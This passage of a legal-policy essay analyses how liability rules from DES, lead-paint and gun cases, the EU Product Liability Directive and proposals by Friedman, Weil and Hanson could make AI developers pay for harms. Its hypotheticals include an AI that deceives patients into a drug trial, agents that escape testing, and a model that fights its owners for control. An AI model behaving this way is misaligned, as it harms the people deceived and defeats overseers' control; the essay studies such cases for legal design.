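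The legislature also tried to apply the statute to pending lawsuits. The Seventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, decided that this would violate the Wisconsin Constitution, according to Hamilton Consulting. Claims from the six years between *Thomas* and the statute therefore went ahead under the old rule. The state's model jury instruction, which the Wisconsin State Law Library lists as *Risk Contribution* (2014), now applies only to cases filed before 1 February 2011.

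Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory* (2021) counts around 170 of these lead-paint lawsuits. Three were tried together in 2019 as test cases and ended in a $6 million judgment against three companies. In April 2021 the Seventh Circuit reversed that judgment in *Burton v. E. I. Du Pont de Nemours*, clearing one company and ordering a new trial for the other two. It concluded that the trial judge had read Wisconsin's products liability law too broadly. The Seventh Circuit could not overrule *Thomas*, because federal judges must follow a state's highest court on questions of state law, but it showed little willingness to extend the rule.

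### Courts that refused because the products or the conduct differed

Justice Prosser noted that no other court had applied any form of market-share liability to lead paint when the Wisconsin Supreme Court did. Pennsylvania's supreme court had refused in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), which the Wisconsin dissenters quoted at length. The paint in that case could have been applied at any time over a hundred years, during which several pigment companies had entered and left the business. The Pennsylvania judges thought market-share liability would almost certainly hold liable companies that could not have made the paint. They added that the pigments differed in formula, lead content and potential toxicity, so a company's sales were a poor guide to the danger it had created.

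In asbestos cases, courts had to decide how much products could differ in danger before market-share liability no longer applied. In *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992), a California appeals court let plaintiffs try to prove a market-share case against brake-pad manufacturers because the pads contained roughly comparable amounts of a single type of asbestos fibre. In *Black v. Abex* (1999), North Dakota's supreme court rejected a market-share claim where the products' asbestos content ranged from 7% to 75%. The decisions do not really conflict, since both courts wanted the products to be about equally dangerous.

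With handguns, the difficulty was the manufacturers' conduct. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained guns, and one survivor, accused manufacturers of selling so carelessly that they supplied the black market. The police never found the gun used to shoot the survivor, but a federal jury awarded damages to him and his mother. Three manufacturers were to pay in proportion to their shares of national handgun sales, the largest being 6.8%. The federal appeals court then asked the New York Court of Appeals whether state law allowed liability on this basis.

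The New York court had gone further than any other for DES in *Hymowitz*, but it held that the gun manufacturers owed these victims no duty of care in how they marketed guns. It also rejected market-share liability, because guns are not identical and investigators can often find out who made a particular one. More importantly, each manufacturer had marketed its guns differently and so had contributed to the illegal trade in its own way and to its own extent. The plaintiffs had not tried to work out how much each was to blame. Under market-share liability, a company that refused to supply suspicious dealers would have owed as much as one that supplied anybody, if both had sold the same number of guns.

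### Weighting shares by danger

Rostron would keep proportional liability in such cases but stop measuring it by sales alone. A court could multiply each company's sales by the danger of each unit and divide the damages in proportion to the results. He thought Wisconsin's rule was already flexible enough for this because it treats market share as only one factor among many. Geistfeld likewise argues that liability should be based on the wrongful risk each defendant created, which may differ from its market share. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), Britain's House of Lords adopted a similar measure for employers who had exposed workers to asbestos.

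Suppose company A sells 60% of the cans of a paint and company B sells 40%, but each can of B's paint is three times as likely to poison a child. For every 60 children A's paint poisons, B's poisons 120 (40 × 3). If 180 children are poisoned and each loses $100,000, their losses total $18 million.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | 60% | 40% |
| Danger of each can, relative to A's | 1 | 3 |
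| Children poisoned | 60 | 120 |
| Harm caused | $6 million | $12 million |
| Payment by market share | $10.8 million | $7.2 million |
| Payment by sales weighted for danger | $6 million | $12 million |

Market-share liability makes A pay $4.8 million for harm that B's paint caused. It also weakens B's reason to improve. Suppose B could make its paint as safe as A's for $5 million. The number of children poisoned by B's paint would fall from 120 to 40, which would prevent $8 million of harm. Under market-share liability, B's payment would fall only from $7.2 million to $4 million. B would leave the paint as it was, because the change would cost more than the $3.2 million it saved. With weighted shares, B would save the full $8 million and make the change.

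In the easiest cases, the court can weight products by choosing a better unit. If B's paint is three times as toxic because it contains three times as much lead, the court can count pounds of lead instead of cans and calculate the right shares from sales records and a laboratory test. In other cases it has to rely on experts. No laboratory could have measured how much each manufacturer's sales practices contributed to gun crime in *Hamilton*, for example. Experts' estimates make a large difference. If B persuades the court that its paint is only twice as toxic, its share drops from 67% to 57% and it saves about $1.7 million. Rostron's proposal deals with the objection that dangerous products are not identical, but the court still needs evidence of how dangerous each one is. In *Skipworth*, it would also have needed to know when the painters had done their work.

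### A lead-paint case without shares

Ten California cities and counties avoided the problem by suing for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that interferes with a whole community's health or safety. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products*, they sought money to remove lead paint from homes rather than damages for particular children. The trial judge found that ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Because the wrong was the promotion, the cities and counties did not have to prove whose pigment was on any particular wall. The judge cleared DuPont and Atlantic Richfield for lack of similar evidence.

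In 2014 the judge ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. Their liability was joint and several, so the judge did not have to set a share for each, and the three were also responsible for lead sold by companies absent from the case. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the decision only for houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after that. The trial court then reduced the fund to about $409 million.

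This route depends heavily on how a state defines a nuisance. Rhode Island's supreme court threw out a similar verdict in 2008 because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint by the time it harmed children. In California, the three companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, a little over a quarter of the original sum. They split it equally, at about $102 million each, although NL Industries (then National Lead) had sold about 85% of the country's white lead pigment in 1900, before Sherwin-Williams made any.

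## AI disasters in which the responsible developer cannot be identified

No court appears to have applied market-share or risk-contribution liability to an AI developer by late 2026. Plaintiffs have not needed either rule because they have known whose product they blamed. The National Law Review reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI over psychological harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* also named its developer, and it settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months, or that person's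 family, can usually identify the developer by finding the account and reading the conversations.

When a hospital loses its patient records to an attacker who used an AI model, it may have only damaged computers to examine, and it was never a customer of the model's developer. To use either market-share or risk-contribution liability, the hospital would have to show that an AI model made the attack possible, that the developers it sued had acted wrongfully, and that it could not reasonably find out whose model was used. For market-share liability, it would also have to show that the models the attacker might have used were about equally dangerous and that it had sued the makers of a substantial share of them.

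### Lior's argument for market share

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) argues that lawyers have either rejected market-share liability for AI too quickly or not explored it. A few very large companies dominate the industry, so a victim could sue companies that make up most of the market. The companies' models also rest on similar methods. Some harms, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing or facial recognition errors, may come to light only after years, as the DES cancers did. Lior also expects the rule to encourage companies to keep track of what they release, but acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it outside the DES cases.

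Her point about concentration is a good one for ordinary commercial use but weaker for crime, because an attacker can download a model from a company with hardly any sales. The similarity of the models' methods also proves less than she suggests. Judges in the lead-paint and asbestos cases asked whether the products were equally dangerous, and two models built the same way can differ greatly in what they can do and what they refuse to do.

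Lior also describes a moral basis for the rule, which other writers have used for self-driving cars and online nuisances. On this view, companies that learn from one another's experience and follow the same safety standards all bear some responsibility when one of them sells a flawed product. But the California judges in *Sindell* rejected a similar argument about imitation and shared standards. Her case is stronger if it rests on the reason they accepted, that careless manufacturers should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim.

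### Logs, watermarks and fingerprints

How often victims would need a share rule depends on how well investigators can identify the model an attacker used. The best evidence is a closed model's log, which can record each request, the answer and the account that sent the request. An attacker may open the account under a false name, but this matters little because the victim needs to identify the developer. The bigger problems are that the developer may have deleted the log, that anyone searching it needs to know what to look for, and that the developer has little reason to search hard for evidence against itself.

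A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the software nudges the model towards one half. In an ordinary 200-word text, about 100 words would come from the favoured halves. Chance alone would produce a count of at least 130 in fewer than one in 50,000 texts, so an investigator with the key who finds 130 has strong evidence of a watermark. But if somebody rewrites half of the text, the count falls to about 115, and chance alone produces a count that high in roughly one in 50 texts. Computer code is harder to watermark than prose because it leaves less choice of words. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can usually skip the watermarking step.

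A fingerprint is a trait that lets investigators recognise a model. The developer may train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, but this works only if investigators can put the question to the attacker's copy. Otherwise they must rely on the style of the model's outputs, which further training can change. A model trained on the outputs of another company's model may also pick up that model's style.

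Evidence of this kind yields only a probability, and under the ordinary standard of proof a developer is liable for the whole loss if that probability exceeds 50% and for nothing otherwise. Take five developers who are equally likely to be the source of a $10 million loss, and a test of style that names the right developer 60% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. If the test names A, there is a 60% chance that A was the source, so A is liable for the whole $10 million. If the test were right only 45% of the time, none of the developers would owe anything. Under the proportional rule that Shavell analysed, A would pay $6 million after the first test and each of the others would pay $1 million. Courts have not extended proportional liability this far, and market-share liability would no longer apply if a test raised the probability that A was the source above 50%.

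### Four kinds of disaster

| Case | Is the source unknown? | Are the models equally dangerous? | Which rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker used an unlogged open-weight model | Yes, if several such models could have done the job | No, because their abilities differ | Risk-contribution liability among the capable open-weight models |
| An attacker used several companies' models in turn | Perhaps only in part | No, because each did a different job | Ordinary but-for causation, with shares set by fault |
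| An autonomous agent of unknown origin | Yes, and so is the person who ran it | No, and some candidates may never have been on sale | Risk-contribution liability, if the court can list the candidates |
| Slow harm from many models at once | There are many sources, in unknown proportions | Perhaps, on average | Market-share liability, in a lawsuit by a government |

Suppose criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers and use it to write a program that destroys a hospital's records, at a cost of $20 million. Investigators establish that eight models could have written the program, five closed and three open-weight. If the developers of the five closed models search their logs and show convincingly that their models weren't used, only three candidates remain. This elimination would have identified the model if only one open-weight model had been capable of writing the program,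 and the hospital could then have relied on ordinary but-for causation. Attacks that require more skill will have fewer candidates.

With three developers left, the hospital needs a rule for dividing liability among them, but market share would be a poor basis for it. Pharmacists filled DES prescriptions with whatever was in stock, so a company's sales were a fair guide to the odds that it had made a particular patient's pills. An attacker, however, can try several models and keep the one that works. Suppose A has 60% of the downloads, B 30% and C 10%, but in tests A's model succeeds at this kind of attack 1% of the time, B's 4% and C's 10%. Multiplying downloads by success rates gives A 21% of the risk, B 43% and C 36%. C would then pay about $7.1 million instead of the $2 million it would owe under market share, and even this is probably too little if attackers seek out the best model.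 The tests should measure what each model can do with its safeguards removed, since anyone who has the weights can try to remove them.

The hospital must still prove that the criminals could not have managed without AI. Ramakrishnan argues that judges relax this requirement when negligence is plain, citing *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). In that case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident follows, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning helps against a known defendant, but it does not help identify which of three developers was responsible if all of them were careless in the same way. If one of the three was careful, it is not liable in negligence, even if the criminals used its model.

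In the second case, the attacker uses A's model to find a flaw in the hospital's software, B's to write the attack code, and C's to write emails that trick the staff into opening it. Each company's log may contain only harmless-looking requests, and nobody will notice the connection without comparing all three. If the attack needed every step, each negligent developer is liable, and under joint and several liability the hospital has to identify only one of them. If it identifies A, it can collect the full $20 million from A, which then cannot identify the other developers that should contribute. Courts created the share rules out of sympathy for injured people, so a negligent company has a weaker claim to use them.

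Under several liability, the hospital recovers only A's share of the loss and has to look for the other developers itself. Market share would not help divide the loss, since finding the flaw may have contributed far more to it than writing the emails. A jury that weighs each company's fault, as Wisconsin juries do, could divide it better. If the attacker had instead sent the same request to all three models and only one had complied, the harm would have a single unknown source, as in the first case.

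An autonomous agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and pursue a goal over many steps without further instructions. If one breaks into a hospital's network and then disappears, the hospital may not know who ran the agent, who wrote the software around the model or who developed the model. Finding the person who ran it would usually make it possible to identify the others, because that person's bills and settings would reveal the model. If the agent depended on a closed model, it had to contact the developer's servers for each decision, so investigators could compare the times of those requests with the agent's movements through the network. If everything ran on private machines, the agent's style may be the only evidence they have.

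Lior would treat an agent somewhat like an employee and hold liable the person or company best able to control it. She expects this to be the developer at first and more often the operator as agents become common. If several parties share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable. This is a sensible way to rank the parties once they are known, but the victim still has to identify them. Market-share liability has a further problem because the agent may have escaped while its developer was still testing the model. A model still in testing has no customers and therefore no market share, however dangerous it is. A court could still assign it a share under risk-contribution liability, but only if the court knew the model existed.

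The fourth case is slow harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts risks by complexity and by how long they take to unfold, and puts diffuse, long-term harms, such as environmental damage, among the hardest to compensate. Suppose people across a state take bad medical advice from a dozen chatbots for ten years, and the state's hospitals spend an extra $500 million treating illnesses that doctors could have caught early. Many patients will have used several chatbots, and some will not know which model powered the one they used. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. The local company is the clearer defendant, and the law has not settled what the American developer owes.

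If the state itself sued, its case would resemble New Hampshire's over polluted groundwater. A developer whose models answered 30% of the medical questions would pay $150 million, and differences between individual patients would average out. Experts could also adjust each developer's share for how dangerous its models were, fairly cheaply, by asking every model the same questions and counting the harmful answers. Proving that chatbots had caused the extra illness would be harder, because late diagnoses have many causes, and Steven Thomas lost his lead-paint case on a similar question of causation.

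### The reward for leaving no log

Ramakrishnan argues that the causation requirement gives a developer that cares only about liability a reason to release its model's weights openly, because harm is then harder to trace to the developer, even though open release is riskier. He thinks the problem is worse under strict liability. Negligence gives the developer some reason not to release the weights, since a jury is more likely to find it careless if it does so without adequate reason.

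He is right that negligence law partly offsets the reward, but the effect is small, because a developer found careless owes nothing if the victims cannot prove that its model harmed them. Share liability would offset more of the reward, because a careless developer could then owe money without such proof. Whether it would remove the reward altogether depends on the version of the rule.

Suppose that a developer with 20% of the market can either log all use of its model or release the weights. Criminals would do $10 million of harm a year with the logged model, all of it traceable, and $30 million with the open one, none of it traceable. Other developers' open-weight models cause a further $70 million of untraceable harm. If every developer is at fault and victims sue over every loss, the developer pays the following amounts each year:

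| Rule | If it logs use | If it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but-for causation | $10 million | $0 |
| Market-share liability with exculpation | $10 million | $20 million |
| Market-share liability without exculpation | $24 million | $20 million |
| Risk-contribution liability with exculpation | $10 million | $30 million |

Under ordinary causation, the developer saves $10 million by leaving no log. California's version of market-share liability reverses this incentive, because the developer can use its logs to prove that it was not the source of the untraceable harm. New York's version does not allow such proof. The developer would pay $10 million there for the harm traced to it and another $14 million towards the untraceable harm, so it would save $4 million by releasing the weights. Market-share liability would therefore encourage record-keeping, as Lior hopes, only where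 a company can use its records to avoid liability.

Even with exculpation, market-share liability can leave a small developer with a dangerous model some financial incentive not to log use. If the same developer had 2% of the market, it would pay $10 million if it logged use but only $2 million if it released the weights. Risk-contribution liability avoids this, at least in theory, by charging the developer for the full $30 million in harm that its open model causes.

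All of these figures depend on a court accepting a log as proof of innocence. To clear itself, a developer has to show that none of its users made the attack with its model, even by requesting it in harmless-looking pieces. No log can prove this with certainty, so requiring certainty would make logging worthless, but accepting a quick search would let companies with poor records escape liability. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers clear themselves only if they had kept logs to a standard fixed in advance and allowed an outside expert to search them.

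### What the EU's new directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. The explanatory recitals in the pre-publication text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extend this to AI systems, including those that customers use through the cloud.

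The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but several rules make this easier. Once she has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, for example because it lacked the logging capability required by law. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The defendant may rebut each of these presumptions.

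All of this helps a claimant who already knows which developer to sue, but no presumption establishes whose model caused the harm. In the example of five equally likely developers, each has a 20% chance of being the source, which few judges would call likely. If a court did, the developers would be jointly and severally liable for the whole loss, because the directive does not provide for proportional shares. A member state could not easily add such a rule, since national law may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive on the matters it covers. The directive does not affect claims on other grounds, so a European court that wanted a share rule would probably have to base it on national fault law.

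One provision of the European Union's directive covers unknown manufacturers. A claimant who cannot identify anyone in the EU who is liable for the product may ask its distributor, which becomes liable itself unless it names such a party or its own supplier within a month. This helps someone who bought an unbranded kettle, but the victim of a cyberattack bought nothing and has no distributor to ask. The time limits help her more. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, who the liable company is, although her claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. The recitals extend the ten years to 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

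The directive also excludes many of the likely victims. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The hospital in the examples could not claim, but a patient injured by the attack might be able to. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity. A company that gives its weights away may still be acting commercially, because the directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. Whether the directive covers many of the releases that leave no log will depend on how courts draw this line.

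National differences may matter too. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted the law needed to implement the directive by June 2026, and that Sweden read the directive's presumptions as effectively reversing the burden of proof. Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

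The directive allows but does not require member states to use existing compensation schemes, or set up new ones, for victims who can find no liable company. These schemes should preferably not use public money.

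## Proposals to charge AI developers for a share of catastrophic risk

After a large enough disaster, victims may know which developer to sue and still recover only a small part of their losses. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability gives a developer no financial reason to choose a release that risks $1 trillion in damage over a more profitable one that risks $5 trillion if either disaster would bankrupt it. Several writers have proposed other ways to make developers pay for risks of this size. The proposals differ most in whether developers would pay after a catastrophe, after a smaller accident that could have become one, or before any harm occurs.

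### Shared liability after a catastrophe

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, all the other frontier developers should cover the excess, each in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness with a formula based on a company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products, much as the US federal deposit insurer uses formulas to set what banks pay.

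He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which American insurers must join. When an insurer fails, the state's association pays the claims that the company can no longer pay, up to a limit, and generally collects the money from the surviving insurers.

Suppose company A, worth $300 billion, causes a $1 trillion loss. Its three rivals owe the remaining $700 billion. For simplicity, let each rival's riskiness be the average of its share of the three companies' computing power and its share of their AI revenue.

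| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of AI revenue | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Riskiness | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Amount owed | $350 billion | $210 billion | $140 billion |
| Value of the company | $600 billion | $150 billion | $400 billion |

The scheme increases the amount the victims collect from $300 billion to $940 billion, but C goes bankrupt over a disaster it did not cause and still leaves $60 billion unpaid. Friedman describes the companies as jointly liable, which suggests B and D should make up the $60 billion, but he also limits each company's share to its riskiness, which suggests they should not.

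Guaranty associations avoid bankrupting surviving insurers by capping each insurer's annual charge, often at about 2% of its premiums. A similar cap would make little sense for AI developers. If B earned $100 billion a year from AI and paid at most 2% of that, it would need 175 years to pay its $350 billion. Insurance failures are usually small compared with the whole industry, but an AI catastrophe might not be. Friedman mentions an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The four companies in the example could together cover only about 9% of that.

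In the example, the rivals pay only after A has nothing left. Friedman calls this an exhaustion threshold and thinks it is the cleanest design, but he doubts it is always the best. A might be close to an important safety discovery when it fails, or less scrupulous companies might buy its assets and hire its staff. He therefore considers starting the rivals' liability earlier, at a fixed sum, at a percentage of what A can pay, or at a point a public authority chooses.

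| When the rivals start to pay | A pays | The rivals owe | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| When A has nothing left | $300 billion | $700 billion | $0 |
| Above a fixed $200 billion | $200 billion | $800 billion | $100 billion |
| Above half of what A can pay | $150 billion | $850 billion | $150 billion |

The earlier triggers leave money with the company that caused the disaster and charge the difference to rivals that did not. This seems hard to justify when bankruptcy courts can often keep a useful business running under new owners. Friedman would reduce the unfairness by treating the rivals' payments as loans that the company at fault must repay over time.

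In his view, the scheme's main attraction is that it would give competitors a reason to watch one another. Suppose B has a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, and A could use it to lower the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. B would save $350 million in expected payments by giving A the tool. Under ordinary tort law, B would save nothing, and it could not easily make money from the tool because others could copy it.

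Friedman also expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits. Competition law might prevent this, so he suggests an explicit exemption. Developers could also set up a mutual insurance company, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members that take more precautions. He thinks developers would do all this better than regulators, because they know more about the technology and can act faster.

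The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the cost. Friedman answers that ordinary tort law already has this problem, since a judgment-proof company leaves its victims to bear whatever damages it cannot pay. His scheme moves that cost to rivals, who can put pressure on a company they suspect has become reckless and would have even more reason to do so. He would also cut off government grants and legal protections to a company whose failure makes the others pay.

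With an exhaustion threshold, this answer is convincing but incomplete. A loses $300 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme does not make A more reckless. But it also gives A no direct reason to prevent its own catastrophe. The riskiness formula rewards A only when another company causes one, and even then it may reward the wrong thing, because a developer can lower its computing power, parameter count and revenue by doing less business but not by testing its models more carefully. Any extra care would therefore have to come mainly from the rivals' pressure.

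### Punitive damages after a near miss

Nobody could collect from A's rivals if the catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the courts. Weil proposes charging for such risks earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A more capable system that was equally willing to deceive might have waited for a chance to do something far more harmful.

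Weil would make the responsible company compensate the injured patients and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk. Courts normally award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but he would use them to charge for what he calls uninsurable risk, the risk of harms so large that a court could not collect the damages. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he put the limit of existing insurance policies at around $10 billion, although his original paper assumed $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that could show it had bought more cover.

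Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

The terms have the following meanings:

- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the company's conduct, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or released the model.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss.
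- *CT* is the total expected harm for which courts could make the company pay.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve her expected injury also halve that risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of this measure over all the harms in *CT*.

Suppose a developer releases a model with one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. Multiplying that by the one-in-10,000 chance gives an *N* of $1 billion. The model also has one chance in ten of injuring 50 patients in a drug trial, each of whom would lose $1 million. The expected loss to the patients, *CT*, is $5 million.

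The trial goes wrong. The model tricked 25 of the patients into joining and miscalculated the doses of the other 25. Precautions against deception would do much more to prevent the catastrophe than precautions against dosing errors, so let *EP* be 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The average is then 0.5.

| | Patient whom the model deceived | Patient who got the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
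| Loss (*CP*) | $1 million | $1 million |
| *CP*/*CT* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *EP*/*EA* | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Punitive damages (*S*) | $360 million | $40 million |

The 50 awards total $10 billion. The developer had a one-in-ten chance of having to pay them, so its expected liability was $1 billion, equal to the uninsurable harm it could expect to cause. It could reduce this liability by making the catastrophe less likely, even if the drug trial remained just as risky.

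The result depends on *CT* being the harm expected before the release. Weil suggests that courts could estimate *CT* from the harm the system actually did, because the company would withdraw the model afterwards. In the example, the actual harm is $50 million, so the awards would total only $1 billion and the expected bill would be $100 million, a tenth of the correct amount. The estimate is accurate only if the near miss was certain to happen.

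Near misses must also be common enough. Weil's rule is that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss. With a limit of $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, just enough for the example. If there were only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each would require $1 trillion in punitive damages, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Extinction risk is even harder to cover. Weil's illustrative one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to *N*, counting only the eight billion people now alive, and would raise the awards in the example to $810 billion.

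Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Weil acknowledges that American courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and that the Constitution limits their ratio to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The example's ratio is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the developer would pay at most $450 million, and its expected bill would be less than 5% of the risk it created. Weil first circulated the proposal in 2024, and Ramakrishnan lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

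Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts may not find many smaller harms closely related to uninsurable risks, and that their estimates would vary widely, so companies might decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than spending on safety. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that juries need not be accurate as long as their errors are not biased, because a company responds to the award it expects on average. This is true of random errors, but if spending on lawyers reliably lowers awards, the errors are biased and Trout's objection still applies.

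Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and relies on the elasticity terms to discourage it. These terms help by putting most of the charge on injuries whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. But a developer that eliminates every near miss pays no punitive damages, no matter how dangerous its model remains.

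### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed extra damages for near misses. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, was concerned with one kind of disaster, in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He reasoned that many accidents would resemble this disaster without going as far, so making owners pay for them would also discourage the worst case. Like Weil, he favoured strict liability and compulsory insurance. His formula for the total damages, with *n* in place of his *N* to avoid confusion with Weil's, is

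*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ⁿ,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose *M*, an amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. The number *n* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
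- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners.

In the drug trial, *H* is $50 million. Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, and the court finds that the system acted as an agent and deceived people, and that its owners monitored it negligently. The company owes $60 million × 2³, or $480 million. If the court also finds that the system could do a wide range of tasks, the amount owed doubles to $960 million. If *F* were 3, the company would owe $1.62 billion for three conditions and $4.86 billion for four.

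Under Hanson's formula, the court never has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Hanson wanted a policy that people could accept whether they thought the danger was large or small, and that would cost little if the danger proved small. Weil likes leaving less to juries but thinks the formula is arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions the same weight, and several are matters of degree. He is right that the formula only loosely follows the risk. In the example, the company would owe the same amount if the chance of killing a million people were one in a million instead of one in 10,000. Still, a company can predict its bill under the formula more easily than it can predict a jury's estimate of *N*.

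Either formula can award a victim far more than she lost, such as $360 million for a patient who lost $1 million. Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, not on who receives the money. Hanson later added that much of it should go to a far broader group than the victims.

### A tax before any harm

A government could instead charge the developer when it trains or releases a powerful model. A tax equal to the expected harm an activity does to others is called a Pigouvian tax. The developer in the example would pay the government $1 billion for the uninsurable risk, whether or not the drug trial went wrong. Trout describes his proposal, state-backed insurance with a compulsory fee for each large training run, as a Pigouvian tax seen from another angle.

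Weil, who once campaigned for a Pigouvian tax on carbon, explained in the AXRP interview why he prefers liability for AI. Someone whose house floods because of climate change cannot sue the responsible emitter, because nearly everyone contributed. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and governments can measure emissions. He thinks that a particular AI system, by contrast, usually harms particular people, who can sue, and that two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

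Weil wants to charge for misalignment, the gap between what a system does and what its makers intended, rather than for AI in general. Suppose two developers train models of equal size. One model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The correct taxes would be $1 billion and $100 million. A tax on size might charge each developer $550 million, so the safer one would pay $450 million too much, and neither could lower its tax by making its model safer.

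The example shows why a tax on size is crude, but his case for liability has two weaknesses. It depends on victims finding out which system harmed them, which may be impossible after an attack with an unlogged open-weight model. His formula also requires an estimate of *N*, the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected before the release, and an accurate tax would require the same estimate. If a jury can estimate *N* after a near miss, a tax authority should be able to make at least a rough estimate beforehand.

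Weil would reply that the tax authority knows less. The way a model fails can show what its developer should have known about the danger. This evidence is a real but limited advantage, because Weil also says that experts should not raise their estimate of the probability merely because an accident happened. The tax authority's advantage is that it can charge every developer, including one whose model gives no warning before a catastrophe.

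### Which charges depend on a cause or a court

| Proposal | Does it divide one loss among companies? | Must someone identify a causer? | Could it charge for a catastrophe that leaves no courts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's shared residual liability | Yes, for the excess | Yes | No |
| Weil's punitive damages | No | Yes, for the near miss | Yes, if a near miss comes first |
| Hanson's formula | No | Yes, for the near miss | Yes, if a near miss comes first |
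| A tax on estimated risk | No | No | Yes |

Only Friedman's proposal is share-based. Weil's formula divides punitive damages among plaintiffs, not among developers, and each developer pays only for the risk from its own conduct. The tax also charges each developer only for its own risk, although it comes close to Glen Robinson's version of risk contribution because nobody has to be injured before the developer pays.

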